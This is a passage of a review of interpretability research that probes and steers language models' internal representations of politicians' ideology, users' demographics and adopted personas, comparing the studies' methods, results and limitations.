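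News outlets don't vote in Congress, so the probes can't simply be detecting memorised voting scores. They could still be detecting political reputation, which Fox News has just as Ted Cruz does. The test shows that lawmakers and outlets share a left–right direction inside the model, but it doesn't show whether that direction is related to writing in their voice.

Essays are a better test in this respect because the prompts name nobody. Kim and colleagues had each model write 90 essays on nine contested issues and averaged the probes' readings. All three averages were slightly conservative: 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama and 0.048 for Vicuna. When they asked the same models for opinions on these issues, however, the results leaned liberal on average. The essay prompts asked for overviews and the opinion prompts for a first-person view, but the mismatch still suggests that a reading of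 zero may not mean "neutral" on text unlike the training prompts. It is safer to use the readings to compare two passages than to call a single essay conservative.

### Steering the model's opinions

Kim and colleagues then steered the models along the probe directions. They had the models continue "Regarding [ISSUE], I believe that" for the nine issues, with seven steering strengths from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative) and six numbers of steered heads, from 16 to 96. This produced 1,134 essays.

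To rate the essays' political slant, the researchers first recruited ten Americans (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) to score 21 of Llama's essays on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, scored the same essays and agreed closely with the average human rating (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o then rated the full set. Because this comparison covered only 21 essays, all by Llama, it is weak evidence that GPT-4o's ratings of the other two models' essays are reliable.

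With 64 or more steered heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Steering therefore moves the text in the expected direction on average, but its strength only loosely predicts the slant of any one essay. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because people take a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion.

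In one printed sample, Llama, steered to the right at strength 20, wrote that all people should be able to marry whoever they choose regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. This looks more like the model's usual answer with a conservative one added than like a conservative's view of marriage.

The effect of steering also depends on which layers are steered. In Llama, steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540 with the rated slant, while steering heads in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022. Yet one of Llama's ten most predictive heads, with a correlation of 0.840, is in layer 26. A lawmaker's politics can therefore be easy to decode in layers where steering has no visible effect on the text.

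In a final experiment, Kim and colleagues steered Llama 2 while asking for opinions on two events after its training data ended, a 2023 strike by US car workers and a nuclear energy law signed in 2024. They gave the model a neutral list of facts about each event. Steering correlated with the rated slant of the answers at 0.470 for the strike and 0.479 for the law. The answers supported the nuclear law in both directions, but they stressed climate change and disadvantaged communities when the model was steered left, and dependence on Russia and China when it was steered right.

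Kim and colleagues ask whether a model memorises or simulates political perspectives. This experiment is their best evidence against pure memorisation, since the model's training data contained no politician's statement on either event, although it did contain many statements on nuclear power, unions and Russia.

### Newer models and other countries

In a Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and the newer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The best heads reached 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833 respectively for the 116th Congress. Results for three Congresses between 1999 and 2005 were nearly as good, so the finding isn't limited to one model or one set of lawmakers.

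Nourji then trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who sat from 1999 to 2004, changing only the institution and the year in the prompt. Political scientists had computed the members' left–right scores from their votes, using the same method as for Congress. The best heads reached correlations of only 0.415 in Llama 2, 0.667 in Llama 3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen. The probes also generalized worse. In Qwen, for example, the correlation was 0.169 lower on held-out members than on training members, compared with a drop of 0.019 for Congress.

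The US Congresses of the same years gave good results, so the age of the data can't be the main reason for the weaker results on the European Parliament. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English text, that much of the writing about them is in other languages, and that Europe's left–right axis may not match the American one. Congress is also easier to probe because its two parties lie far apart, while the European Parliament has many groups whose scores overlap.

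Kim and colleagues had found a similar weakness in a different test. They applied their US-trained Llama probes to 411 parties in other countries and got a correlation of 0.531 with left–right scores based on the parties' manifestos. The correlation was 0.920 for New Zealand and 0.845 for the United Kingdom, but weak or negative for some other countries. Each country's correlation is based on only a handful of parties.

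Even a high rank correlation does not measure the distances between parties. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much weight the main parties in Japan and South Korea give to various issues, and checked the answers against coded manifestos. When asked which of four parties stressed an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When asked to place one party on a four-step scale, they were right 22.4% of the time, less than the 37.9% they would have scored by always giving the same answer. The study used ordinary questions about emphasis, not probes, but a probe could similarly rank foreign parties correctly even if the model represents the distances between them inaccurately.

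### Reversing the letters of a name

In Nourji's most important experiment, a control, the prompt gave the model the name of a member of the 116th Congress and asked it to reverse the characters and output nothing else. The prompt did not mention politics or ask the model to write a statement or play a role. Nourji then trained probes on the model's activations from these prompts to predict the members' real DW-NOMINATE scores.

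| Task in the prompt | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by a member of the 116th Congress | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Statement by a member of an earlier Congress (1999–2005) | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| Statement by a member of the European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Reversing the name of a member of the 116th Congress | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

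The probes still reached 0.68 to 0.77. The model evidently retrieves information about Elizabeth Warren's politics from her name even when its task is to spell the name backwards. Much of the signal that Kim and colleagues found is therefore knowledge about a recognised name, which the model can retrieve without adopting the role. If a probe places Warren on the left, this is good evidence that the model has information about her, but only weak evidence that it has taken up her point of view.

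*C-QUERI* (2025) presents a dataset of questions from US congressional hearings and uses it to train a classifier to predict the questioner's party. Accuracy jumped to 92% when the text included the speakers' names. The paper describes the jump as a sign that language models' representations of names already carry partisan information, though the classifier may have learned some of those names during its training.

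Parts of a name can be informative too. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mapped politicians from many countries by how similarly models treat them, and found no consistent separation by ideology. Politicians clustered by nationality and, especially when they were less well known, by first name. This doesn't contradict the probing results, because a probe can find an ideological direction that is too minor to shape the overall map. But it suggests that a probe could use first names as a shortcut. Most women in the 116th Congress were Democrats, so a probe that responds to female first names would do better than chance even on lawmakers absent from the model's training data.

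The statement scores are between 0.08 and 0.20 higher than the reversal scores, but this difference may not be due to the role, because the prompts also differ in other ways. The statement prompt calls the person a US politician, gives a year and repeats the name just before the probe takes its reading. This helps with a name like Adam Smith, who was a Democratic congressman from Washington State as well as an economist. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.771 requires almost no ordering within parties, and 0.68 is lower than perfect knowledge of party would give. The statement prompt may therefore help the model recall more about each person.

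A fairer control would keep the wording and change only the role, for instance by asking for an encyclopedia entry about the senator instead of a statement by her. An even better control would ask for a statement by Ted Cruz about Elizabeth Warren and then for one by Warren about Cruz. Both prompts contain both names, so if a probe detects the role, its output should match the speaker's politics. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji ran this comparison.

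### What the control leaves standing

When Nourji shuffled the scores, the correlations fell to about zero, so even allowing for the control, the models hold real information about these people's politics.

Nourji also ranked all the heads in each model by how well they predicted ideology. The rankings for Congress and the European Parliament correlated closely, at 0.85 to 0.92, but their correlations with the ranking from the name-reversal task were lower, at 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji takes this as a sign that a political prompt adds structure beyond name recognition, and that the models partly reuse the same heads for American and European politics.

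The second conclusion is less secure than it looks from the numbers. The Congress and European prompts are worded almost identically, while the reversal prompt is worded very differently. The same heads might do well on the first two because they carry any kind of information from a name to the words "said that". Probing the statement prompts for something unpolitical, such as the politicians' ages, would show whether the ranking is specific to politics.

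Stronger evidence comes from text without a politician's name in the prompt. The steered opinions on the strike and the nuclear law are one example, and a study of politicians' tweets is another. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train probes on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the author's party from a single tweet. The probes were close to chance in the first layers and good from layer 14 on. At layer 18, the cross-validated AUC was 0.935 (chance is 0.5).

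The same model was right only 64.4% of the time when asked directly for the author's party. Tam concludes that it encodes much more partisan information than its answers show. The comparison is not quite fair, because AUC and accuracy are different measures and the probe was trained on a huge number of labelled tweets, while the model got no examples. Members of Congress also post hundreds of tweets each, so a probe can learn personal habits and recurring slogans unless all of a member's tweets are in the same part of the data.

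Tam then steered the model along this direction on 150 prompts. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage when steered left and with a warning about a nightmare for taxpayers when steered right. Steering sometimes made the model invent quotations from real politicians, usually ones on the side it was steered toward. Asked for good places to move to, the model recommended Austin and Portland when steered left and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on which car to buy didn't take on a partisan slant.

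Removing the direction worked less well than adding to it. With the direction removed, the model still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care, a recognisably conservative position. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore it. The probe's direction had a far higher AUC than the difference between the average Republican and the average Democratic tweet, which had an AUC of 0.715.

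*The Neutral Mask* (2026) applied Tam's direction to 84 prompts in both the chat model and the base model, the version before developers trained it to be an assistant. It concludes that assistant training leaves the partisan structure intact, even though the model's output appears neutral. That fits the view that a model acquires such representations by learning to predict partisan text.

Tam's results make it hard to argue that probes find only names, but they don't show that probes find adopted personas. Tam describes the direction as part of the model's representation of its user, but the probe was trained on tweets by people who were neither the user nor a character the model was playing. No one in these studies has tested whether Tam's direction is the same as Kim and colleagues'.

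### Tasks the direction changes

If a direction represents ideology in general, steering a model along it should affect more than the tone of an essay. Zhang (2025) tested this with Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*. Zhang trained probes on lawmakers' names using Kim and colleagues' method, and steered the models during three tasks.

The first task was to judge whether 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written them in the names of 40 lawmakers, on six issues such as abortion and military aid to Ukraine. Llama 2 labeled most of the statements conservative when Zhang steered it to the left, and most of them liberal when Zhang steered it to the right. The model seemed to judge the statements relative to its new position.

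In Llama 2, the correlation between steering strength and the average label had a magnitude between 0.72 and 0.99, depending on the number of steered heads. Qwen mostly behaved the same way. Llama 3.1 usually did the opposite and labeled more statements liberal when Zhang steered it to the left. Zhang attributes this to the model not separating its own leaning from the leaning of the statements it labels. Steering to the left may also simply make the word "liberal" more likely. Each correlation rests on only seven averages, so the larger ones indicate a steady trend but not necessarily a large effect, and the smaller ones may be noise.

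In the second task, which matters most for personas, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden in all three models, however hard Zhang steered. Steering to the right moved the conservative persona slightly towards Trump in Llama 3.1 and Qwen, but made it more likely to vote for Biden in Llama 2.

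Zhang's master's thesis (2026), also titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, offers several explanations. The model's vote may depend on other information, such as what it knows about the candidates. The words "as a liberal" may already have pushed the activations so far that steering adds little. The training that makes models helpful and inoffensive may also favor Biden. Or the model may just associate "liberal" with "Biden" and need no representation of an outlook to answer. Whichever explanation is right, an explicit persona affected the answer far more than the probe's direction did. A researcher who used the direction to monitor or control that persona could easily be misled.

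In the third task, the models had to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. Strong steering to the left introduced phrases such as "systemic oppression" despite the instruction, while strong steering to the right often made the text incoherent. This is a reason to doubt that steering with equal strength in each direction has equal and opposite effects.

The thesis also extends the method to pictures. Zhang trained a probe on text prompts with lawmakers' names and applied it to the activations of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both text and images. On 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the probe's readings correlated at 0.54 with the members' voting scores. For 1,367 images that members posted on Twitter, the correlation between a member's average reading and voting score was 0.58. In a collection of ordinary photographs, pictures of cowboys and open farmland gave conservative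 readings, and pictures of dense cities and Pride flags gave liberal ones.

Zhang concedes that the model may recognise some of the faces, and that the design can't fully separate ideology from knowledge of politicians and their parties. Zhang responds that a direction derived from names also affects judgments of statements, wording and images, which suggests that the model has fused politicians, parties, ideology and cultural symbols into one representation. This is a plausible interpretation of the transfer results, but if it is right, a high probe score could come from a conservative speaker, a conservative topic or a photograph of a ranch.

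### One axis or several

All these probes place people on a single line from left to right. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a line mixes different concepts. Its example is France's National Front, which many people call far right but supports left-leaning economic policies.

Hu and colleagues split politics into four dimensions: equality versus markets, global cooperation versus the nation, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. They used GPT-4o to write left- and right-leaning statements for each dimension, based on 970 news headlines. They looked for a direction for each dimension in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes classified held-out statements with average accuracies of 92% to 96%, depending on the model.

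Hu and colleagues found that in layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, was close to the direction for state authority, which their scheme counts as right-wing. The cosine similarity was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, and it fell to −0.17 by layer 28. They read this as a confusion that is resolved in later layers. However, the method behind these figures was the least accurate of the three they tried. It looks for the largest source of variation between paired statements, so the overlap in layer 8 might reflect something other than politics.

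Their comparison of probes is more persuasive. A probe trained on a single left–right axis did nearly as well as the specialised ones on statements like those in its training data. Its accuracy dropped on statements based on an online political quiz and a media-bias test, while the specialised probes remained highly accurate. A single-axis probe may therefore pass the usual held-out test without capturing what the different left-wing positions have in common.

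A single axis describes members of Congress fairly well. In a talk on their paper, Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that it accounts for 83% of the variation in how members vote. It describes ordinary people less well. Someone who wants much higher taxes on the rich and a ban on abortion might score −0.8 on economics and 0.8 on social questions. On a single axis, this person would average zero, the same as a voter with mild views on both, so a probe for that axis could not tell the two personas apart.

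## Probes for age, gender, race, religion and other stated backgrounds

A prompt can also define a persona by background alone, as in "a 70-year-old Hindu woman". Researchers have trained accurate probes for these traits, but mostly to infer the background of a text's author or a chatbot's user. No one seems to have tested directly whether these probes also work for an identity the model adopts.

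### From authors to users

In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tried to predict writers' gender and age from the activations of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two families of older models that turn text into vectors but don't hold conversations. They averaged the activations over each text and trained a small non-linear probe on the result. With the large version of RoBERTa, the probe's F1 score for gender was 80.7% on Facebook posts by public figures but only 57.3% on posts by members of Congress, whose more formal writing reveals less about them. Scores kept rising as the model's training text increased from 1 million words to about 30 billion, whereas knowledge of grammar levels off much earlier.

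Chen and colleagues' dashboard used probes for the user's background rather than an author's. The original probes read the end of an added sentence about the user. They also trained *control probes*, which read the last token of the user's own message. The control probes were slightly less accurate (91–96%, against 94–98% for the original probes) but better for steering.

To compare the two kinds of probe, the researchers steered the chatbot to answer as if for contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult, on 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 judged which answer was meant for which user. Its judgments were right for 93–100% of questions with the control probes and 80–93% with the original probes. So the direction that best predicts an attribute is not always the one that changes the output most.

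Garg has since shown that the accuracy figures are weak evidence about the model. A text-only classifier trained on the same conversations was right 92–98% of the time, about as often as the dashboard's best probes and slightly more often than the control probes. The chatbots that generated the conversations wrote them to reflect the user's attribute, so the classifier could identify the attribute from the wording. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy fell to 76–90%, so some of the clues were probably specific to the model that wrote the text.

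Garg concludes that the probes neither establish nor rule out that the model has an internal picture of the user. This objection doesn't apply to the steering results, but Chen and colleagues tested steering on questions they picked because the answers might depend on the attribute. Garg's caution also applies to *Reading Between the Prompts*, where many users stated their group outright and the probes reached 100% accuracy by the middle layers.

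### From a stated attribute to a name or a job

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training probes on users who state an attribute and testing them on users who only hint at it. They used four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States.

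They wrote 2,500 prompts in which a user states a gender (male or female), a race (Black or White) and a class (rich or poor). Each prompt also mentions someone with a different attribute, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probe has to learn which attribute belongs to the user. A quarter of the prompts were in languages other than English. The probes were logistic regressions on the residual stream at the last token. On held-out prompts, AUC was above 0.98 for all three attributes in the three larger models, and above 0.92 in OLMo.

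Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the same probes to prompts that stated none of these attributes. For names, they used the 50 most common American first names for each gender and the 50 most common surnames for each race. In Magistral, the probes reached an AUC of 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from surnames.

They also tested 50 occupations and compared the probes' readings with US government figures for each occupation's share of women and hourly wage. The table shows the Spearman correlations for the three larger models.

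| Model | AUC on stated attributes (average) | Gender reading and share of women | Class reading and wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 0.995 | 0.785 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.990 | 0.823 | 0.701 |

The gender readings closely match the gender makeup of the workforce. The class readings are much weaker in two of the three models, even though the probes identified stated class almost perfectly. High accuracy on stated attributes therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on indirect cues.

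A third test used 59 items, such as foods, sports and vehicles. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans had rated how male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor each item seemed. For pairs of items with clearly different ratings, GPT-OSS matched the human ordering about 80% of the time for gender and race and 68% for class, compared with 50% for guessing. On class, it was barely better than guessing for music (53%) and clothes (51%).

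These associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's training data is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could sample it and count how often the people mentioned in each job were women. The share of women in a job correlated at 0.795 with the probe's gender reading for that job.

The transfer to names and jobs shows that the probes learned more than phrases like "I'm a woman". It is weaker evidence that the model represents its *user*, because older word embeddings, which gave every word a single vector, also linked jobs and sports to gender, race and class, and they had no user to represent. A useful control would be to give the name or job to somebody else, as in "My dentist is called Jamal", and check that the probe's output doesn't change. The probes passed such a test for stated attributes, but in the tests with names, jobs and tastes, the cue always belonged to the user.

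These probes may be unreliable. *What gives you away*, a forum post about rebuilding the dashboard's probes for Llama-3.2-3B, reports that the gender probe scored "My husband and I" as slightly *more* male than "My wife and I". The probe seems to have attributed the husband's gender to the speaker.

### What the directions do to recommendations

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found some causal evidence by steering. When they asked a model to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, pushing the activations along the race direction moved its answers steadily from one country to the other. Similarly, steering along the gender direction changed its guess of the user's first name, and steering along the class direction changed whether it guessed Manhattan or the South Bronx. These questions are all about the attribute itself or something very close to it, so the results don't show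 how much the direction matters when the user wants something else.

To study advice, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti told GPT-OSS and GPT-5 which sport a user played, as a remembered fact, and asked which of two jobs would suit the user. Each of the 200 pairs had one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female job. GPT-5 chose the male job 82.7% of the time for users who played a male-associated sport.

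For users with a female-associated sport, the figure was 62.5%. They describe this in the text as male jobs too, but their chart's caption suggests that it counts jobs typical of the user's inferred gender. The sport shifted GPT-5's choice by about 20 points if the text is right, and by about 45 if the caption is. Yet GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. In a separate test with remembered first names, GPT-OSS recommended dance and zumba about twice as often to users with female names.

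Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the internal representations shape such advice. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that gendered cues change it. They couldn't inspect GPT-5's activations, and they don't report steering GPT-OSS while it gave the advice. Perhaps boxing leads a model to suggest physically demanding jobs regardless of how it represents the user's gender. Removing the gender direction and asking again would help separate the two explanations.

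### Different cues for the same group

If a model had one internal variable for "the user is Black", every cue that conveys this should change its behavior in roughly the same way. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. The study used no activation probes. The "probing" in the title of an earlier version, *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, means adding cues to prompts and comparing the answers.

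Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, legal or salary advice in cases where the user's race and gender should make no difference. They conveyed race in four ways: a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation with a user from the group, or a translation of the request into African American English. For every question, they measured how far the cue moved the average answer from the answer without a cue, and they correlated these shifts across questions.

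The correlation was about 0.66 between different cues for the same group and about 0.98 between cues of the same kind for different groups, such as a typically Black and a typically White name. So the form of the cue mattered more than the group. Part of the 0.98 may come from adding any line to the prompt, but in that case adding a line has a larger effect than race.

Conclusions about bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue indicated higher outcomes for Black users while another indicated lower ones, a difference too large to be noise.

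Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models directly for the user's race. Llama 3.1 identified Black users 99.4% of the time from an explicit label, 14.5% from dialect, and 5–11% from names, depending on the list. OLMo2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice, so it was apparently responding to features of the language itself. Even readability predicted the answers in every combination of model and task.

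An activation probe trained on one kind of cue may have learned to detect the cue rather than the background it suggests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's transfer tests address part of this worry well, but they didn't include dialect, the cue that agreed least with the others. A harder problem is that a probe could work on every cue and still predict behavior badly. In OLMo2's case, even a valid probe for inferred race would presumably have shown nothing while the advice changed.

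Probes can sort surnames by race almost perfectly, yet models rarely name the race of a user from a first name. The two studies used different names, mostly different models, and different measures. AUC depends only on whether Black-associated names score higher than White-associated ones, so a probe can rank the names correctly even if the model answers "White" or "unknown" for nearly all of them.

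*What gives you away* shows this gap between ranking and level. Its gender probe gave neutral messages a 94% probability of coming from a man, and adding "as a mum of three" lowered this only to about 50%. Adding "as a dad of three" moved the reading about equally far in the other direction. Such a probe can be used to compare two prompts, but it is unreliable for classifying a single user.

The post also shows that small cues can change the predictions, using 520 pairs of messages that differed in one feature. Adding an emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant cases, always from male to female, and more complex grammar raised the predicted level of education. Changing from American to British spelling had almost no effect. The pattern was very similar in three other models. Persona prompts also contain such cues, since "You're a granny from Leeds" and "Respond as a female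 British pensioner" describe much the same person in very different registers.

### Does a user direction work for an adopted persona?

All these attributes belong to the user. If a 72-year-old asks for a diary entry by a teenager, the model needs both ages, and a single direction for age could hardly represent them separately at the same token.

If the model represents age along the same direction for whoever is speaking, as Sofroniew and colleagues found for emotions, a probe trained on users' messages might detect the teenager's age once the diary begins. If the model represents its own role separately, the probe would miss it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes could also fail because they were trained to ignore everyone except the user, and that may include the character the model is playing.

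A researcher could test this directly by training a probe on users of different ages, then applying it to four kinds of prompt, in which an old or young user asks the model to write as an old or young persona. If the probe's readings follow the user's age in all four, the direction is specific to users. If they follow the persona's age while the model writes, the direction also represents the age of adopted personas. If they rise whenever anyone in the prompt is old, the probe detects little more than the topic of old age.

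Among existing work on adopted personas, *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) compares which neurons are active during a reply when the model has a demographic persona and when it has none. This can show that a persona changes the processing, but the comparison doesn't include a user with the same attribute. Any transfer from user to persona would also require a concept to keep the same direction when the model takes on a different viewpoint, an assumption that *Persona Perspectives* (2026) challenges.

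In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced how an assigned persona affects answers to objective questions. They found that the early feed-forward layers turn the persona's tokens into richer representations, which attention heads in the middle layers use to shape the output. These layers are a plausible place to look for a persona, but the study doesn't show whether the model processes a user's stated identity the same way.

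### Fourteen outlooks, from agreeableness to moral nihilism

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) studied outlooks rather than demographic groups. It covered 14 personas: five personality traits, five ethical positions (virtue ethics, cultural relativism, deontology, utilitarianism and moral nihilism) and four political positions (conservative, liberal, anti-immigration and anti-LGBTQ rights). Each persona had 300 statements that such a person would agree with, such as "I believe strongly in family values and traditions", and 300 that didn't match. A language model wrote and labelled all the statements.

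The study then ran the statements through Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B without prompting them to play the person. It therefore concerns how models represent the expression of an outlook, which may differ from how they represent an outlook they have adopted.

Cintas and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each statement, reduced them to their main dimensions of variation, and measured the distance between matching and non-matching statements in each layer. The distance was greatest in layers 20 to 31, the last third of the model. For agreeableness in Llama 3, it rose from 0.4 in layer 1 to 27.6 in layer 31.

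Part of that rise occurs because vectors in the residual stream tend to grow longer from layer to layer, which increases all distances. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups and so doesn't depend on overall length, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. Separation improves with depth, but much of it is already present in layer 1.

Other studies point to earlier layers. *PersonaManifold* (2026) instructed the model with about 2,000 written personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and took its readings from layers 12 to 20, where it reports finding most of the persona information. Kim and colleagues' best attention heads for politicians were also mostly in the middle layers. The results may differ because some tasks involve reading a statement and others involve adopting a persona. They may also differ because of the measures used, since a probe can be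 highly accurate in a layer where the groups are still close together.

Cintas and colleagues compared outlooks by applying a method called Deep Scan to the last layer of Llama 3. For each of the layer's 4,096 activations, Deep Scan computes how unusual the value for a matching statement is compared with the values for non-matching statements. It then searches for the set of activations and statements that are most unusual together.

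The five ethical positions shared 719 activations, or 17.6% of the total, and each had only 15 to 57 unique to it. The four political outlooks shared 386 (9.4%), and each had 84 to 227 unique to it. Cintas and colleagues conclude that political views occupy more distinct regions, while ethical theories such as nihilism and utilitarianism overlap.

Their other results complicate this contrast. Among the political outlooks, conservative and liberal statements overlapped most, perhaps because both are about politics in general. When the researchers tried to separate each political outlook from the other three, 97% of the statements they selected as anti-LGBTQ, a single-issue outlook, were correct, against 57% for the broader liberal outlook. Moral nihilism was also easy to isolate, at 96%, even though it shares many activations with other ethical positions. The number of shared activations is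 therefore a poor guide to whether a probe could tell two outlooks apart. The study is correlational, as Cintas and colleagues acknowledge, and didn't test whether changing these activations changes what a model writes.

### How many directions does a persona take up?

A persona could affect many directions in a model's activations, though a probe finds only one. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) counted the directions affected when models were told to follow a persona instruction. They gave 350 mathematics problems to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with and without the instruction, and averaged the activations over the whole prompt.

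They then applied iterative nullspace projection, the erasure method of Elazar and colleagues, which trains a probe, erases its direction and repeats. They stopped when a new probe's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The erased directions make up the *persona subspace*.

In layer 20, this took 18 to 23 directions in Llama and 26 to 36 in Qwen, out of several thousand dimensions. Only two of the six personas were cultural identities. An instruction to respond like an Indian assistant took 20 directions in Llama and 33 in Qwen, and an instruction to respond only in Chinese took 23 and 36. The other personas concerned style or behavior, such as using emoji or sounding frustrated.

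It is tempting to read these numbers as the number of separate traits in a persona, but the procedure can remove more directions than it needs to. Suppose there are only two activations. The second encodes the topic of the prompt, as 0 or 4. The first is the topic plus 1 if the persona is present, and the topic minus 1 if it is absent:

| Prompt | Original activations | After removing the probe's direction | After removing the first activation |
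|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, topic 0 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Persona, topic 4 | (5, 4) | (4.5, 4.5) | (0, 4) |
| No persona, topic 0 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| No persona, topic 4 | (3, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) | (0, 4) |

The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels the topic and gives 1 or −1. Removing its direction, (1, −1), replaces both activations with their average. A new probe with a threshold of 4 can still get three of the four prompts right, so the loop removes a second direction, which also erases the topic. Removing only the first activation would have hidden the persona completely. The 18 to 36 directions are therefore enough to hide a persona from linear probes, but fewer might also work.

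After the removal in Llama, linear probes were right 49–55% of the time, but non-linear probes were still right 63–79% of the time, so some information about the persona remained in a form that no single direction captures.

Malik and ElSherief also changed the strength of the persona subspace while the model wrote its answer. In Llama, weakening the subspace reduced the measured presence of Indian culture by 79%, and strengthening it increased that presence by 93%. Adding or subtracting a single direction, the usual way of steering, had almost no effect on this persona. For the Chinese instruction, weakening the subspace reduced the use of Chinese by 44% in Llama but only 8% in Qwen, and strengthening it made no significant difference in either model.

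This is better causal evidence about an adopted identity than anything from the user probes. However, only the persona prompts contained the word "Indian", and the averages included its tokens, so the probes could succeed by detecting the instruction. The comparison was also between an Indian assistant and an ordinary one, so it doesn't show whether the same directions would distinguish an Indian persona from a Pakistani one, or a Hindu from a Sikh.

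### Religious and non-religious life stances

There is little direct evidence on life stances. Cintas and colleagues included no religious or atheist persona among their 14 personas, and neither Bouchaud and Ramaciotti nor Chen and colleagues probed for religion. The few studies that involve religious groups mostly start from survey answers, for example by steering a model from one group's answers towards another's. Robbani included groups defined by both race and religion, but found only weak structure for the combination.

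The ethical positions are the nearest substitute for religion, but not a close one. A Catholic and an atheist can both be deontologists, and two Catholics can disagree about whether consequences justify a lie. Anti-LGBTQ views are more common in some religious groups than in others, but a probe for them would misclassify religious liberals and secular conservatives.

The results for other attributes suggest that a probe for life stance might detect politics or culture instead. If most of the evangelical personas in the training set are conservative and most of the atheists liberal, the probe can score well by detecting politics, just as a probe can learn a template. A name like Muhammad or a mention of Diwali is evidence of a person's cultural background, but many people keep the festivals of a religion they no longer believe in.

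Atheist personas pose a separate problem because having no religion may be a model's default. The gender probe in *What gives you away* classified neutral messages as male, and a religion probe might similarly classify every prompt that doesn't mention God as secular. It would then appear to identify atheist personas without detecting anything specific to them. To check for this, a study would need to include prompts without a persona as a separate category and distinguish committed humanists from people who never think about religion.

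A single scale from secular to devout would also be too coarse, because a devout Hindu and a devout Baptist would score alike despite their different religions. A more informative probe would have a category for each religion or nonreligious worldview and would be tested on personas matched for country, age and politics.

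## Comparing probes with real survey answers

Most of the probes described so far predict a label for a person or persona, such as a senator's voting score or a user's gender. A harder task is to predict how real members of a group answered a survey question. If the prompt names Protestants and asks about gun laws, the correct output is the share of real Protestants who chose each answer. The word "Protestant" doesn't contain those percentages, so a good prediction could show that the model has accurate information about the group, not just that it represents which group the prompt names.

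### Opinion polls as labels

The survey answers usually come from the American Trends Panel, a series of US polls by the Pew Research Center. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 of these polls. Each poll asks thousands of people roughly 100 multiple-choice questions and records their demographic background. The researchers used the weighted responses to compute what share of each of 60 demographic groups chose each option for every question. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, SubPOP, with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers.

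The label is now a distribution, such as 70% "yes" and 30% "no", and so is the prediction. A common measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π, π̂) = Σₖ πₖ ln(πₖ / π̂ₖ)

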